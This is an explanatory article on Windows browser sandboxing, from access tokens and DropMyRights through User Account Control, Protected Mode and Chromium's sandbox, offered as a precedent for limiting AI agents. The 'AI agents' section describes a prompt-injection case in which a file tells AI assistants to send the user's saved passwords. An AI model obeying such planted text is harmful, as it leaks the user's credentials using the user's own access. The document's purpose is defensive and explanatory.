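# Browser sandboxing as a precedent for limiting the permissions of AI agents on a user's computer

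## How a program acquires its user's access, and what this meant for Internet Explorer 6

Browser sandboxing means running a web browser with less access to the computer than its user has. It grew out of a security problem of the early 2000s. Browsers process pages written by strangers, and a browser started in the ordinary way could do anything its user could do. On Windows, the first remedies, such as Microsoft's small DropMyRights tool from 2004, took rights away from the browser as it started. Later browsers moved much of their code into a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, write or contact and is enforced from outside the program. In the mid-2020s, people began to run AI agents on their own computers. These are programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and uses the person's accounts. They too start with the user's access, and engineers have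 turned to the browser measures to limit them. How well these measures suit agents depends on how a program gets its access.

### Tokens and access control lists

A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory and access rights. Windows stores those rights in an access token, an object attached to the process. Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?* describes how Windows Server 2003, a close relative of Windows XP, creates a token when a user logs in. Windows verifies the user's credentials and looks up the security identifiers (SIDs) of the user and of every group the user belongs to. A SID is the value Windows uses to identify a user, a group or a login session. A component named the Local Security Authority builds a token from these SIDs and adds a list of privileges. Windows then attaches a copy of the token to every process that runs on the user's behalf.

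"Privileges" here means only abilities that aren't tied to a particular object, such as setting the system clock or shutting the machine down. Access to a particular object, such as a file or an entry in the registry (the Windows database of settings), depends on that object's access control list (ACL), which records which SIDs may do what with it.

When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the process's token with the file's list. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, Windows reads the entries in order and skips any whose SID is missing from the token. If an entry denies one of the requested rights, the request fails immediately. The request succeeds once the entries read so far have together allowed every requested right. If the list ends before then, the request fails, even though no entry denied it. A file with no list is open to everyone. Because Windows stops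 reading once the result is settled, the order of entries can change the result. Microsoft (2007) recommends putting denials first so that the results are sensible.

Suppose Maria has an ordinary account on a home PC and belongs to the group Users. The ACL on her letter to the bank has a single entry, which allows Maria to read and write it. The ACL on the Windows system folder, much simplified, has one entry that lets Administrators do anything and another that lets Users read files and run programs. When Maria starts a word processor, its token holds the SIDs for Maria and for Users.

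- The word processor asks to read and write the letter. The one entry matches Maria's SID and allows both rights, so Windows grants the request.
- It then asks to write a file into the system folder. Windows skips the first entry, because the token has no SID for Administrators. The second entry matches but allows only reading and running. The list ends with "write" outstanding, and Windows refuses.
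- Someone adds Maria's account to Administrators, and she logs in again. Her new token holds the extra SID, the first entry now matches, and the same request from the same word processor succeeds.

Microsoft's *Default Access Control Settings in Windows 2000* describes real defaults from the period, which granted access by group in much this way. If Maria now starts a game she downloaded yesterday, its process receives a copy of the same token, so the game can open the letter to the bank as easily as the word processor can. The check depends on whose token the process carries, not on which program requests access or what Maria wanted when she started it.

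### Least privilege and ambient authority

Computer scientists had a principle against this arrangement long before Windows existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do when it errs. They added that when someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. Maria's game violates least privilege even on her ordinary account, because it has access to her letters, which no game needs.

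The second idea, ambient authority, explains why such violations are so common. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term for authority that a program exercises without having selected it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. A program on Windows or Unix asks for a file by name, without presenting any authorisation specific to that file, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the permissions of the account the program runs under. The paper favours capability systems, in which a program must hold a specific reference to each thing it uses, and whoever starts the program decides which references to give it.

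Miller and colleagues also explained why ACL systems assign permissions to whole accounts. An access control list has to name the parties it admits, and a list of processes would be hard to maintain because they come and go by the minute. The lists therefore name accounts and groups, which are stable. They knew of no ACL system that treated each running process as a separate party. Windows did make it possible to restrict a single process, because each process carries its own copy of the token and software can weaken one copy without changing the rest, as DropMyRights later did.

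### Internet Explorer 6

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, the same year as Windows XP. *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to Windows Vista*, which Heaton wrote at Microsoft a few years later, describes a browser's work as downloading a page, displaying it, and repeating this when the user clicks a link. A browser needs access to few system resources to do this. Yet browsers of the time ran with all the privileges of the logged-on user, so malicious code that took over the browser could do whatever the user could do.

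For most people that meant control of the whole machine, because most people ran Windows as administrators. *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities*, a Microsoft Research report by Chen, Dunagan and colleagues (2005), described this as the normal state of Windows systems. Merrifield, in *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*, wrote that least privilege was not in active use on most Windows systems. These Microsoft writers gave no measured figure for how many people ran as administrators and did not separate home users from office workers. But their accounts agree, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

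The habit arose partly because many programs failed without administrator rights. Chen and colleagues found a Microsoft support article that listed 188 of them, and their other examples included a *Bob the Builder* game for children and the tax program TurboTax. The error messages were often misleading, so a person who tried a limited account could lose hours looking for the real fault. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, gave another reason in eWeek's *Users Overlook XPs Non-Admin Security*, saying that most users did not know they could set up limited accounts.

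To measure how much of this access everyday work needed, Chen and colleagues logged the security checks on one of their own machines during three two-hour stretches of office time. Between 315,000 and 423,000 checks in each stretch involved the user's token, and between 2,049 and 2,717 of those would have come out differently had the user not been an administrator. That is about six in a thousand, and they noted that failed checks rarely have any effect a user would notice. One machine in a research laboratory is weak evidence about home computers, but it suggests that programs spent most of the day holding rights they did not use. The few checks that did matter were still enough to stop a tax program from running.

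An intruder could use the spare rights. *Browsing the Web and Reading E-mail Safely as an Administrator* (Howard, 2004) gives the example of a variant of the Bagle e-mail worm, which wrote files into the Windows system folder, shut down other processes, switched off the Windows firewall and deleted machine-wide registry settings. All of these steps fail if the person running the e-mail program is not an administrator. Howard pointed out that Bagle depended on a person making a mistake, not on a programming flaw.

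Download.Ject, an attack of June 2004, needed no such mistake, and it shows how little kept a web page from gaining the user's full rights. As a defence, Internet Explorer sorted content into zones, giving little trust to pages from the internet and a great deal to files already on the user's disk. But the browser enforced these zones itself, and it ran with the user's token, so nothing outside the browser would catch a sorting error.

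The attackers first broke into web servers that ran version 5.0 of IIS, Microsoft's server software, and lacked an update from April. They used these servers to infect visitors through a flaw that the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004) describes in detail. A page opened a dialog box from one of its frames, and the server then sent a delayed redirection that pointed the frame to a file on the visitor's disk. Internet Explorer still relied on its stored record of the frame's original source, so it misjudged which zone the dialog belonged to. With the right timing, the attacker's script ran with the trust reserved for local files and could then run any code "with the privileges of the user running IE". Manion (2004), in *Important Internet Explorer Update Available*, warned that software installed in this way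 could steal financial information.

Keeping the computer up to date did not help much. The browser flaw had been public since 3 June, but when the attack came to light on 24 June, Microsoft had a fix for only the server half, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Interim Fix Released for Critical IE Flaw* (2004) reported; testers of the coming Service Pack 2 for Windows XP were already safe. Microsoft released a stopgap change to the browser's settings on 2 July. Microsoft (2004) said it knew of no widespread impact on customers and that the source, in Russia, went offline on 24 June. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, wrote that a large number of servers were involved, according to Bekker (2004) in *'Sophisticated' Download.Ject Jumps into Microsoft's Security Holes*. These accounts can both be true, because Microsoft was describing harm to customers rather than the number of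 servers involved.

The CERT Coordination Center listed seven remedies in its note, including applying a patch, switching off scripts, using antivirus software and using a different browser. It did not list running Internet Explorer with fewer rights, although it stated in the same note that the attacker's code would run with the user's rights.

In *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web* (2006), Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues at the University of Washington measured how often a browser met hostile pages. They chose 45,000 web pages, 5,000 from each of eight kinds of site (such as games, music, news and pirated software) and 5,000 found by following links at random. They opened each page in Internet Explorer 6 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer they could discard afterwards. If a visit started an unexpected process, wrote files outside the browser's usual folders, changed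 sensitive registry entries or caused a crash, they scanned the virtual machine for spyware. They ran the whole test twice, once with the browser set to answer "yes" to every security prompt and once with "no". An infection after "no" generally meant that the page had exploited a flaw in the browser.

| Crawl of 45,000 pages | Pages that infected the machine after "yes" | Pages that infected it after "no" |
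|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,675 (5.9%) | 690 (1.5%) |
| October 2005, same pages | 1,548 (3.4%) | 37 (0.1%) |
| October 2005, newly chosen pages | 186 (0.4%) | 92 (0.2%) |

Of the 690 pages behind the 1.5% figure, 500 were on game sites from just three domains. Among the randomly chosen pages, only six in 5,000 attacked successfully. Moshchuk and colleagues also deliberately used Windows XP without its service packs, because most known attacks targeted older configurations, so a well-maintained PC would have fared better. They thought that automatic updates, anti-spyware tools and lawsuits against distributors might explain part of the fall by October. Firefox, tested that month on a separate set of 45,000 pages, picked up spyware from 36, in every case only with the user's consent. Firefox then had about 8% of the market against 83% for Internet Explorer, so attackers also had less reason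 to target it.

The study does not state what kind of account the test browser ran under, and it did not compare administrators with limited users. It therefore measures how often hostile code got past the browser, but not how much a weaker token would have limited that code. In Maria's example, spyware without the Administrators SID could not have written to the system folder, but it could still have read the letter to the bank.

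### AI agents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal set by a user. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, is the part that interacts with the computer.

Suppose Maria asks a coding agent to find out why a test in her project fails. The harness sends the model her request and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that requests an action, in this case running the test. The harness runs the command, adds the error message to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model, which may then call a tool to read a file or change a line. This continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. By default, the harness carries a copy of Maria's token, like any other process, and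 so do the commands it starts. When one of these commands opens a file, Windows performs the same check as if Maria had typed the command herself.

For an agent, the counterpart to a hostile web page is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. Maria's request, the error message and any file or web page all reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell her instructions from a stranger's. A file that came with some borrowed code might include a sentence telling AI assistants to send the user's saved passwords to a certain address. If the model follows it, its next output is a tool call to send the passwords, and the harness carries it out with Maria's access. The attackers behind Download.Ject first had to find a programming flaw in the browser. Prompt injection can succeed even when the harness works exactly as its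 developers intended, so it is closer to Bagle, the worm that relied on persuasion.

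## Restricted tokens and DropMyRights

In 2004, security specialists advised people not to log in to Windows as administrators. They could use a limited account instead and, for the occasional task that needed more privileges, use Run As, a Windows command that starts a single program under a different account. Michael Howard gave the same advice but made an exception for one of his office computers, because he used it to install the latest daily build of Windows, which only an administrator can do. He published DropMyRights in November 2004 for people who also needed to log in as administrators.

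Minasi (2005), in *Set Your Sights on DropMyRights*, called this the "anti-RunAs" approach. The user stays an administrator and reduces the rights of only the few programs that deal with the internet. Other programs keep their administrator rights, including TurboTax, which Chen and colleagues had listed among those that failed without such rights.

### Three ways to weaken a token

DropMyRights relies on restricted tokens. A restricted token is a copy of an access token that gives a process less access than the original. Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens* lists three ways to make one: remove privileges, mark some SIDs as deny-only, or add a list of restricting SIDs.

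Removing a privilege is the simplest. A process whose token lacks the privilege to load device drivers cannot load one.

A SID marked as deny-only stays in the token. Windows still obeys any entry in an access control list that denies access to that SID, but ignores any entry that allows it. Mark Russinovich, who wrote a widely used set of Windows tools, explained in Microsoft's *Running as Limited User* why Windows does not simply delete the SID. Suppose a user belongs to Administrators, and a folder's list denies access to Administrators but allows it to that user. If a restricted token lacked the Administrators SID, Windows would skip the denial and reach the entry for the user, so the restricted program could open a folder that the user's ordinary programs cannot.

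Restricting SIDs add a second access check. Windows first checks the request against the token's ordinary SIDs, then checks it again using only the SIDs on the restricting list. It grants the request only if both checks allow every right the process asked for:

> access granted = access allowed to the token's enabled SIDs ∩ access allowed to its restricting SIDs

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two. Deny-only SIDs still count in the first check, where they can only take access away. If the token has no restricting list, Windows uses only the first check. Because the result is an overlap, adding a SID to the restricting list can never give a process access that the user's own SIDs would not.

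### The three calls

The user creates a shortcut that runs DropMyRights with the browser's location and, optionally, a letter for the level of restriction: N for normal (the default), C for constrained or U for untrusted. DropMyRights then calls three Windows functions.

1. **SaferCreateLevel** opens a reference to a ready-made level of restriction. The levels belong to a Windows XP feature known both as SAFER and as Software Restriction Policies. At this point no token has changed.
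2. **SaferComputeTokenFromLevel** applies the level to a token and returns a restricted copy. DropMyRights does not specify a token to start from. In that case, according to Microsoft's *SaferComputeTokenFromLevel function (winsafer.h)*, Windows uses the token of the running program, which here is the user's own. The original stays as it was, so the user's other programs lose nothing.
3. **CreateProcessAsUser** starts the browser with the restricted copy. A program normally needs a special privilege to start a process with a token of its choice, and usually only parts of Windows itself hold it. Windows waives this requirement when the token is a restricted version of the caller's own, so any program can start another with fewer rights than it has, and the user does not have to enter a password.

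DropMyRights then exits, so it does not monitor the browser or filter its requests. Windows applies its ordinary access check to the weaker token. Any program the browser starts will normally inherit that token.

Howard printed the contents of an example administrator's token before and after each level of restriction:

| Token | Administrators SID | Restricting SIDs | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
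| Full administrator | Enabled | None | 20 |
| Normal (N) | Deny-only | None | 1 |
| Constrained (C) | Deny-only | Domain Users, Everyone, Users, Interactive, Authenticated Users, Local, Restricted | 1 |
| Untrusted (U) | Deny-only | Everyone, Users, Interactive, Authenticated Users, Restricted | 1 |

The 19 lost privileges include loading drivers, taking ownership of other people's files and debugging other users' processes. The one remaining privilege, Bypass Traverse Checking, lets a program open a file it has rights to even if it has no rights to the folders above it. According to Minasi, the untrusted level also removes the user's membership of Domain Users and Authenticated Users.

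### A system file and a letter at each level

Maria's account is now in the Administrators group, and she starts her browser through DropMyRights. The system folder's access control list still gives Administrators full access and lets Users read files and run programs. The list on her letter to the bank still has one entry, which lets Maria read and write it.

| Browser's token | Files in the system folder | Maria's letter |
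|---|---|---|
| Full administrator | Everything | Read, write |
| Normal | Read, run | Read, write |
| Constrained | {read, run} ∩ {read, run} = {read, run} | {read, write} ∩ { } = { } |
| Untrusted | {read, run} ∩ {read, run} = {read, run} | {read, write} ∩ { } = { } |

At the normal level, Windows ignores the entry that gives Administrators full access, because the Administrators SID is now deny-only. The entry for Users still applies, so the browser can read system files but not replace them. The letter is as exposed as before, because its only entry is for Maria, whose SID is still enabled.

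At the constrained level, access to the system folder is the same, because Users is also on the restricting list. But the browser cannot even read the letter. Its request passes the first check and fails the second, because the letter's access control list names only Maria and the restricting list contains only groups.

Howard wrote that the largest change was between the full administrator and normal levels, which is true for privileges and system files. For Maria's documents, the largest change is between normal and constrained, where the browser goes from full access to none. No level allows partial access, such as access to a single downloads folder. Maria could create a folder whose access control list lets Users read and write. A constrained browser could then use it, but so could every other program or person on the computer with the Users SID.

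### What the Beagle worm could still do

Howard listed only those actions of the Bagle (or Beagle) worm that, by his account, needed administrator rights. In *URGENT*, a warning on the SANS Internet Storm Center's website, Hale reported that the worm also added itself to the list of programs that start when the user logs in and opened a back door on network port 81. The table applies the normal level's token to both sets of actions.

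| The worm's action | Outcome at the normal level |
|---|---|
| Write files, including downloaded ones, to the system folder | Fails, because the folder lets only Administrators write |
| Switch off the Windows Firewall | Fails, because this is a setting for the whole machine |
| Delete machine-wide registry values | Fails for the same reason |
| Shut down other processes | Fails against processes of the system and other accounts, but can succeed against the user's own |
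| Add itself to the user's start-up list | Succeeds, because the list is in the user's own part of the registry |
| Open a back door on port 81 | Succeeds, although the firewall is still on and may block connections from outside |

Howard listed shutting down processes among the actions that fail, which is true for a security program that runs as a system service. But Russinovich pointed out in a later Microsoft article, *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, that Windows by default gives an account full access to its own processes. The worm could therefore still have closed the user's other programs.

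The start-up entry is a more serious gap. DropMyRights weakens only the programs started through it. At the next login, Windows starts everything on the user's start-up list with the user's usual token, which for an administrator is the full one. An attacker confined to the normal level could then gain administrator rights. A reader of Howard's blog raised a version of this problem in January 2005, asking about a shortcut placed in the user's start-up folder. This worm would probably have failed anyway, because it appears to have kept its program file in the system folder, so the start-up entry would have pointed to a file that did not exist. A worm that saved its file among the user's documents would have avoided this problem. The constrained level closes the gap because it makes the user's part of the registry read-only and denies the browser access to the user's folders.

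### Why the normal level was a weak barrier

Russinovich offered a feature much like DropMyRights in his tool PsExec and acknowledged its main defect, that "processes running in the sandbox are running as you". A browser at the normal level can read and change every document, saved password file and message store that its user can.

Malicious code in the restricted browser can also interfere with the user's other programs, some of which still have administrator rights. Russinovich described two general ways it can do this, by inserting instructions into one of the user's unrestricted processes or by sending simulated keystrokes and mouse clicks to an unrestricted program's window. To block the second, Microsoft's documentation recommends running a restricted program on a separate desktop, which is an isolated set of windows. DropMyRights leaves the desktop setting blank, so the browser shares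 a desktop with the user's other programs. A separate limited account is a stronger barrier because its processes don't automatically have access to another account's files or processes.

Russinovich still recommended the technique to administrators who would not change accounts. He wrote that malware authors had not bothered to write code to escape it because so few people used it. That was a sound reason for an individual in 2006, but the protection would have weakened as more people adopted the technique.

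Howard made similar concessions. When a reader asked about luring attacks, in which restricted code gets a more powerful program to act for it, he replied that SAFER did nothing to prevent them, though it might limit the damage. He also wrote that the technique was no substitute for logging in without administrator rights.

### Why people did not simply use the stricter levels

The constrained level solves the problem of Maria's letter, but few programs of the time could work under it. Windows XP already offered a similar restriction through a tick box in its Run As window, "Protect my computer and data from unauthorized program activity". Microsoft's *Running restricted*, by Aaron Margosis, explains that programs started this way could not write to the registry or open the user's profile, the set of folders that holds documents, cookies and temporary files. Outlook Express, Microsoft's free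 e-mail program, did not start because it kept all its data there.

Internet Explorer started, but with odd faults. The command to open a link in a new window did nothing, toolbars moved or vanished, and typing an address could produce an error message about the user's desktop folder before the page loaded. The browser could not open encrypted (https) pages, which ruled out online banking and most shopping. Margosis used the option only for sites he wanted to prevent from writing to his disk.

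In a follow-up, *Browsing the Web and Reading E-mail Safely as an Administrator, Part 2*, Howard (2005) wrote that the constrained and untrusted levels had broken too many programs for his readers, in ways that were hard to diagnose. He still used the constrained level himself to visit sites full of attack code, but recommended the normal level to everyone else. His colleagues had tested the normal level with Internet Explorer, Office 2003, Outlook Express, two messaging programs and Windows Media Player.

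Programmers had written this software assuming that a program could always reach its user's files and settings. Removing that access at startup, without changing the program, left the browser unable to do ordinary work. The normal level avoided such failures by letting the browser keep that access, so it did not protect the user's files and settings.

### Restriction by policy

DropMyRights also depended on the user remembering to click the right shortcut. Clicking a link in an e-mail message or opening a saved web page could start Internet Explorer directly, with the full token. Stevens (2009), in *Preventing Malicious Documents from Compromising Windows Machines*, later ran into the same problem with document readers, which start when someone opens a file from a folder, a browser or an e-mail message.

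In a follow-up in January 2005, Howard explained how to have Windows restrict a program without relying on a special shortcut. Software Restriction Policies let an administrator write rules about programs, and Windows applies the rules whenever a process starts. The policy editor in Windows XP showed only two settings, Disallowed, which blocks a program, and Unrestricted, which gives it the user's full token. Adding a value to the registry revealed a third, Basic User, which is the same as the normal level of DropMyRights. An administrator could then apply Basic User to `iexplore.exe` in its usual folder, and Internet Explorer would start with the restricted token whether the user clicked a shortcut, a link or a saved page.

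The rule identified the browser by its location on the disk, so a copy of `iexplore.exe` on the desktop ran with full rights. Howard suggested keeping such a copy for administrative tasks. Readers reported side effects in comments on Microsoft's *SAFER and Internet Explorer* (2005). One had two copies of the browser and found that links opened in whichever had run last, so a person who had just used the unrestricted copy could accidentally browse with it. Another found that a button in MSN Messenger opened Internet Explorer as an administrator despite the rule. Howard replied that he would need to find out how Messenger started the browser.

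Stevens at first dismissed the policy method because users can get around it, but he changed his mind within a day. He explained in *Quickpost* (Stevens, 2009) that anyone who could evade the rule was already an administrator and had nothing to gain by doing so. The rule was meant to protect that person from hostile files, which it could do even if the user could switch it off. When he applied the rule to Adobe Reader, Windows blocked the program's attempt to write to the system folder.

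Microsoft did not carry the intermediate levels into AppLocker, the later Windows feature for controlling which programs may run. According to Microsoft, AppLocker supports only full trust and blocking. Howard wrote in Microsoft's *Update on DropMyRights* that Windows Vista had made his tool unnecessary, because Vista users were no longer administrators by default.

### Evidence that removing administrator rights helps

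Squire (2005), in *Reducing browser privileges*, tested DropMyRights directly in a small experiment. Squire opened a list of hostile websites in Internet Explorer inside a virtual machine, scanned the machine for viruses, and repeated the visits with the browser at different privilege levels. With full administrator rights, unknown programs and toolbars appeared, the machine slowed down, and the scan found seven infections before it crashed. At the normal level, pop-up windows still appeared but no unexplained programs did, and the scan found four viruses. The scan found no viruses at the constrained level. gHacks' *Drop my Rights* reproduces these results.

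These results fall in the order the access checks would predict, since an attack can save malicious files in the user's own folders at the normal level but not at the constrained one. The exact numbers are unreliable because Squire reported a single run at each level, the first scan never finished, and hostile sites can deliver different attacks on each visit.

A test by the magazine eWeek appears to give a better result. According to Microsoft's *Malware and administrative rights*, it found no persistent malware on the system whose user was not an administrator. This is compatible with Squire's finding, because a virus scan also counts files that would never run again, while persistent malware has to survive a restart. The tests also differed in setup, since Squire ran a browser with reduced rights within an administrator's session.

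Much of the method's value came from attackers' habits. Stevens wrote in 2009 that, excluding attacks aimed at a particular victim, almost all the attack code he had seen in malicious documents downloaded a program, saved it in the Windows system folder and ran it from there. Without administrator rights, the program can't be saved there, so the attack fails. Attackers could have avoided this by saving the program in one of the user's own folders, and those who target a particular victim have more reason to adapt their code.

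The most frequently quoted figures come from BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for managing administrator rights and so benefits when the figures are high. Each year it counted how many of the flaws Microsoft rated critical could have been "mitigated" by removing those rights. Haber (2019) reported 81% for 2018 in *BeyondTrust Research Discovers that 81 Percent of Critical Microsoft Vulnerabilities Mitigated*. BeyondTrust's *Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report 2020* (2020) reported 77% of 192 critical flaws for 2019, and 100% of those in Internet Explorer and Edge. BeyondTrust (2021) reported 56% for 2020.

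BeyondTrust counted a flaw as mitigated if Microsoft's security bulletin contained standard wording saying that users with fewer rights "could be less impacted" than administrators. It did not test any of the flaws, so the percentages measure how often Microsoft used that wording. A flaw that let an attacker read all of Maria's letters but not replace system files would count as mitigated, because the attacker would have done more harm with an administrator's token.

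The percentages also do not measure attacks. A flaw that nobody ever exploited counts as much as one that criminals used against thousands of people, and a worm like Bagle, which people are tricked into running, does not appear at all. The drop of 21 percentage points between 2019 and 2020 suggests that the result also depends heavily on which flaws researchers report in a given year. The bulletins compared accounts with different rights, not programs with restricted tokens. DropMyRights presumably helped less than a separate limited account, because it left open routes back to administrator rights that such an account closes.

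The series ended because Microsoft changed the format of its bulletins after November 2020 and no longer included the wording consistently. BeyondTrust's *Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report 2026* (2026) cites a historical figure of 75% but has no current one. It reports that 509 of the 1,273 Microsoft flaws published in 2025, or 40%, were elevation-of-privilege flaws, which let an attacker gain more rights than they started with. An intruder who breaks into a limited process can use such a flaw to become an administrator, so limiting a program's rights works best on a system that is also up to date.

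In BeyondTrust's 2020 report, Windows security specialist Sami Laiho said that removing administrator rights is very effective against most traditional malware but only slows the spread of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. People need permission to change their own files, so ransomware running with that permission can still encrypt them.

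## How browsers moved from fewer rights to full sandboxes

DropMyRights reduced the rights of only the programs that a user started through it, and at its normal level it still let the browser access the user's own files. Later designs closed these gaps one at a time. Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to the public in January 2007, closed the first by starting every program with reduced rights and raising them only if the user agreed.

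### Two tokens for each administrator

The Windows XP setup program made every account it created an administrator, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. On a new Vista computer, only the first account was an administrator, and even its programs normally ran without administrator rights. When an administrator logged in, Vista created two linked tokens, one with full rights and one filtered. In the filtered token, the Administrators SID was deny-only and the administrative privileges were removed, much as they were at DropMyRights' normal level. Vista started the desktop with the filtered token, and every program the user opened from there inherited it. If a program needed the full token, Windows asked the user for approval. Microsoft named this system User Account Control.

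A worm could still add itself to the user's start-up list, but at the next login it would get the filtered token instead of the full one. It also no longer mattered whether Maria opened her browser from a special shortcut or from a link in an e-mail.

Both tokens still carried Maria's SID, so any program she ran could read and change her letter to the bank. Because they also shared one set of folders and settings, a program with the filtered token could write a setting that a program running as administrator would later follow. *Evolving the Windows User Model*, by a Microsoft engineer writing as spoofy (2025), traces many of the known ways around User Account Control to this shared profile. Microsoft's announced replacement, Administrator protection, runs administrative tasks in a separate account with its own profile.

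### Integrity levels and Protected Mode

User Account Control still gave Maria's browser and her word processor the same access. Vista also added a label that could tell them apart. Every token carries an integrity level, which records how far Windows should trust the process: untrusted, low, medium, high or system. Ordinary programs run at medium, and programs with an administrator's full token run at high. Files and other objects have levels too, and Windows treats an object without a label as medium. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* gives the default rule, which is that a process cannot write to an object above its own level, whatever the access control list allows:

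> write allowed = the access control list allows it, and process level ≥ object level
>
> read allowed = the access control list allows it

A browser running at the low level with Maria's SID could therefore read her letter but not change it. Vista also stopped lower-level processes from sending potentially damaging messages to the windows of higher-level ones. This blocked the simulated keystrokes and clicks that Russinovich had described as a way to escape a restricted browser.

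On Vista, Internet Explorer 7 ran at the low level when it displayed ordinary websites. Microsoft called this Protected Mode. Friedman, a member of the browser's security team, explained in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* that attack code in this mode could not install software, put files in the user's Startup folder or take over the browser's settings, even if the user was an administrator.

Taking away write access could easily have caused the kind of faults Margosis had seen on Windows XP. Microsoft avoided most of them by changing the browser. It gave Internet Explorer separate low-level folders for cookies, history and temporary files, and redirected many writes by older add-ons to private copies. It also moved a few operations into brokers, which are trusted processes that have wider access and perform selected actions for a restricted process. Microsoft's *Application Compatibility*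 describes two, one that saved files outside the low-level folders and one that installed add-ons. When Maria saved a picture from a web page, the process displaying the page could not write the file, so the broker showed the Save As window and wrote it.

Attackers can target a broker. Microsoft warned developers that the process calling a broker might be running malicious code, so the broker had to check all the data it received and confirm sensitive actions with the user.

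Protected Mode did not stop attack code in the browser from reading Maria's letter and sending it to a stranger. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* states that integrity levels were "not intended as an application sandbox" and that preventing the disclosure of information was not a goal. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that people upload pictures to websites, which a browser cannot do without read access to their files. Internet Explorer therefore kept read access to all of Maria's files so that she could upload any of them.

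### AppContainer

Microsoft removed this general read access in 2012, with Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8. A new option, Enhanced Protected Mode, ran web pages in an AppContainer, a Windows mechanism that blocks reading and writing across most of the system. Microsoft's *Understanding Enhanced Protected Mode* explains that a program in an AppContainer has only the capabilities on a declared list. Internet Explorer's list included access to the internet and the computer's location, but not to the user's document libraries.

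The browser now relied on a broker to upload files. The broker gave it temporary access to a file only when the user clicked Open in the upload window, according to *Enhanced Protected Mode*, an announcement by the browser's developers.

The AppContainer also limited network access, which integrity levels had not done. A process displaying a web page could not accept incoming connections or contact other programs on the same computer. If the user had marked the network as private in Windows, such as a home network, the page could not reach other devices on it either. This protected badly secured home routers from hostile pages, but it could stop the owner from opening the router's settings page.

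Windows 8 had two versions of the browser. The full-screen version, which did not load add-ons, used the AppContainer for internet pages by default. The desktop version left the AppContainer off by default because very few toolbars and other add-ons could work inside it. To make an add-on work there, its developer would have had to write a broker for reading files as well as for writing them, which Microsoft called a significant undertaking that required a thorough security audit. Unless they turned the AppContainer on, people who used the desktop version still had only the protection introduced in 2007.

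### Chromium's renderer and broker

Google had already restricted file reading in 2008, when it released Chrome and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) said that flawless code was almost impossible in a project of that size, and that a browser spends most of its time processing untrusted material. Chromium's developers therefore designed the browser assuming that attackers would sometimes take over part of it.

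Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how the developers divided the browser's work between a renderer and a broker. The renderer reads the code of a web page, runs its scripts, decodes its images and produces a picture of the page. The broker, which they call the browser kernel, runs with the user's permissions. It manages windows, cookies, saved passwords and downloads, and handles all contact with the network and the disk. The renderer has to go through the broker to reach anything outside its own memory.

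The developers put the riskiest work in the renderer even where this was awkward. To show a website's small icon, the broker downloads the image file but sends it to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have a history of security flaws. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels, which the broker copies to the screen.

Chromium's *Sandbox* describes four mechanisms that restrict the renderer on Windows. The table compares them with the restrictions on a browser started through DropMyRights at its normal level.

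| Mechanism | Effect on Chromium's renderer | Browser under DropMyRights |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted token | Can open almost no file or registry entry | Can open all of the user's files |
| Job object, a Windows feature that sets limits on a group of processes | Cannot start other programs or use the clipboard | Can do both |
| Separate desktop | Cannot send messages to the user's windows or watch the user's activity in them | Shares a desktop with the user's other programs |
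| Untrusted integrity level | Can write to almost nothing, even if another mechanism fails | No equivalent on Windows XP |

The token is much stricter than any that DropMyRights could produce. Its only enabled SID is the one for the current login session. All the others, including Maria's own, are deny-only. The restricting list contains a single SID, S-1-0-0, which stands for nobody, so access control lists have no reason to name it. Both access checks therefore come out empty for Maria's letter, and for the system folder too:

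> { } ∩ { } = { }

A program with no access at all would normally fail to start, so Chromium's renderer tightens its token after it has loaded but before it processes any web content. The broker then opens the few objects the renderer needs and gives it handles, or references, to them. Windows checks access when a process opens an object, so the renderer can use a handle to an object it could not have opened itself. This resembles the capability systems that Miller and colleagues favoured.

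The barrier is incomplete. Drives in the old FAT32 format, common on USB sticks in 2008, have no access control lists, so Windows cannot block the renderer's access to files on them. The renderer can also make requests to the core of Windows, where a flaw might let attack code escape. On newer versions of Windows, Chromium blocks a large group of these requests and adds AppContainer restrictions that block direct network access.

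### Uploading one file

The broker can make exceptions to the sandbox through fixed rules, such as one that allows a process to read log files whose names match a pattern. Chromium sets these rules before the sandboxed process starts and cannot change them while the process runs. They don't work for uploads, such as when Maria attaches her letter to a webmail message, because nobody knows in advance which file the user will pick.

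1. She clicks the attachment button. Windows delivers the click to the broker, which forwards it to the renderer because she is working in the page and not in the address bar.
2. The renderer recognises the button as a file upload control and asks the broker to show a file picker.
3. The broker opens the picker with Maria's ordinary access, so she can browse all her folders. The renderer cannot click in the picker, because it is confined to a different desktop.
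4. Maria selects the letter. The broker records that this renderer may upload this file.
5. The renderer asks the broker to send the letter. The broker finds it in the record and sends it. If attack code in the renderer asked for her tax return instead, the broker would refuse.
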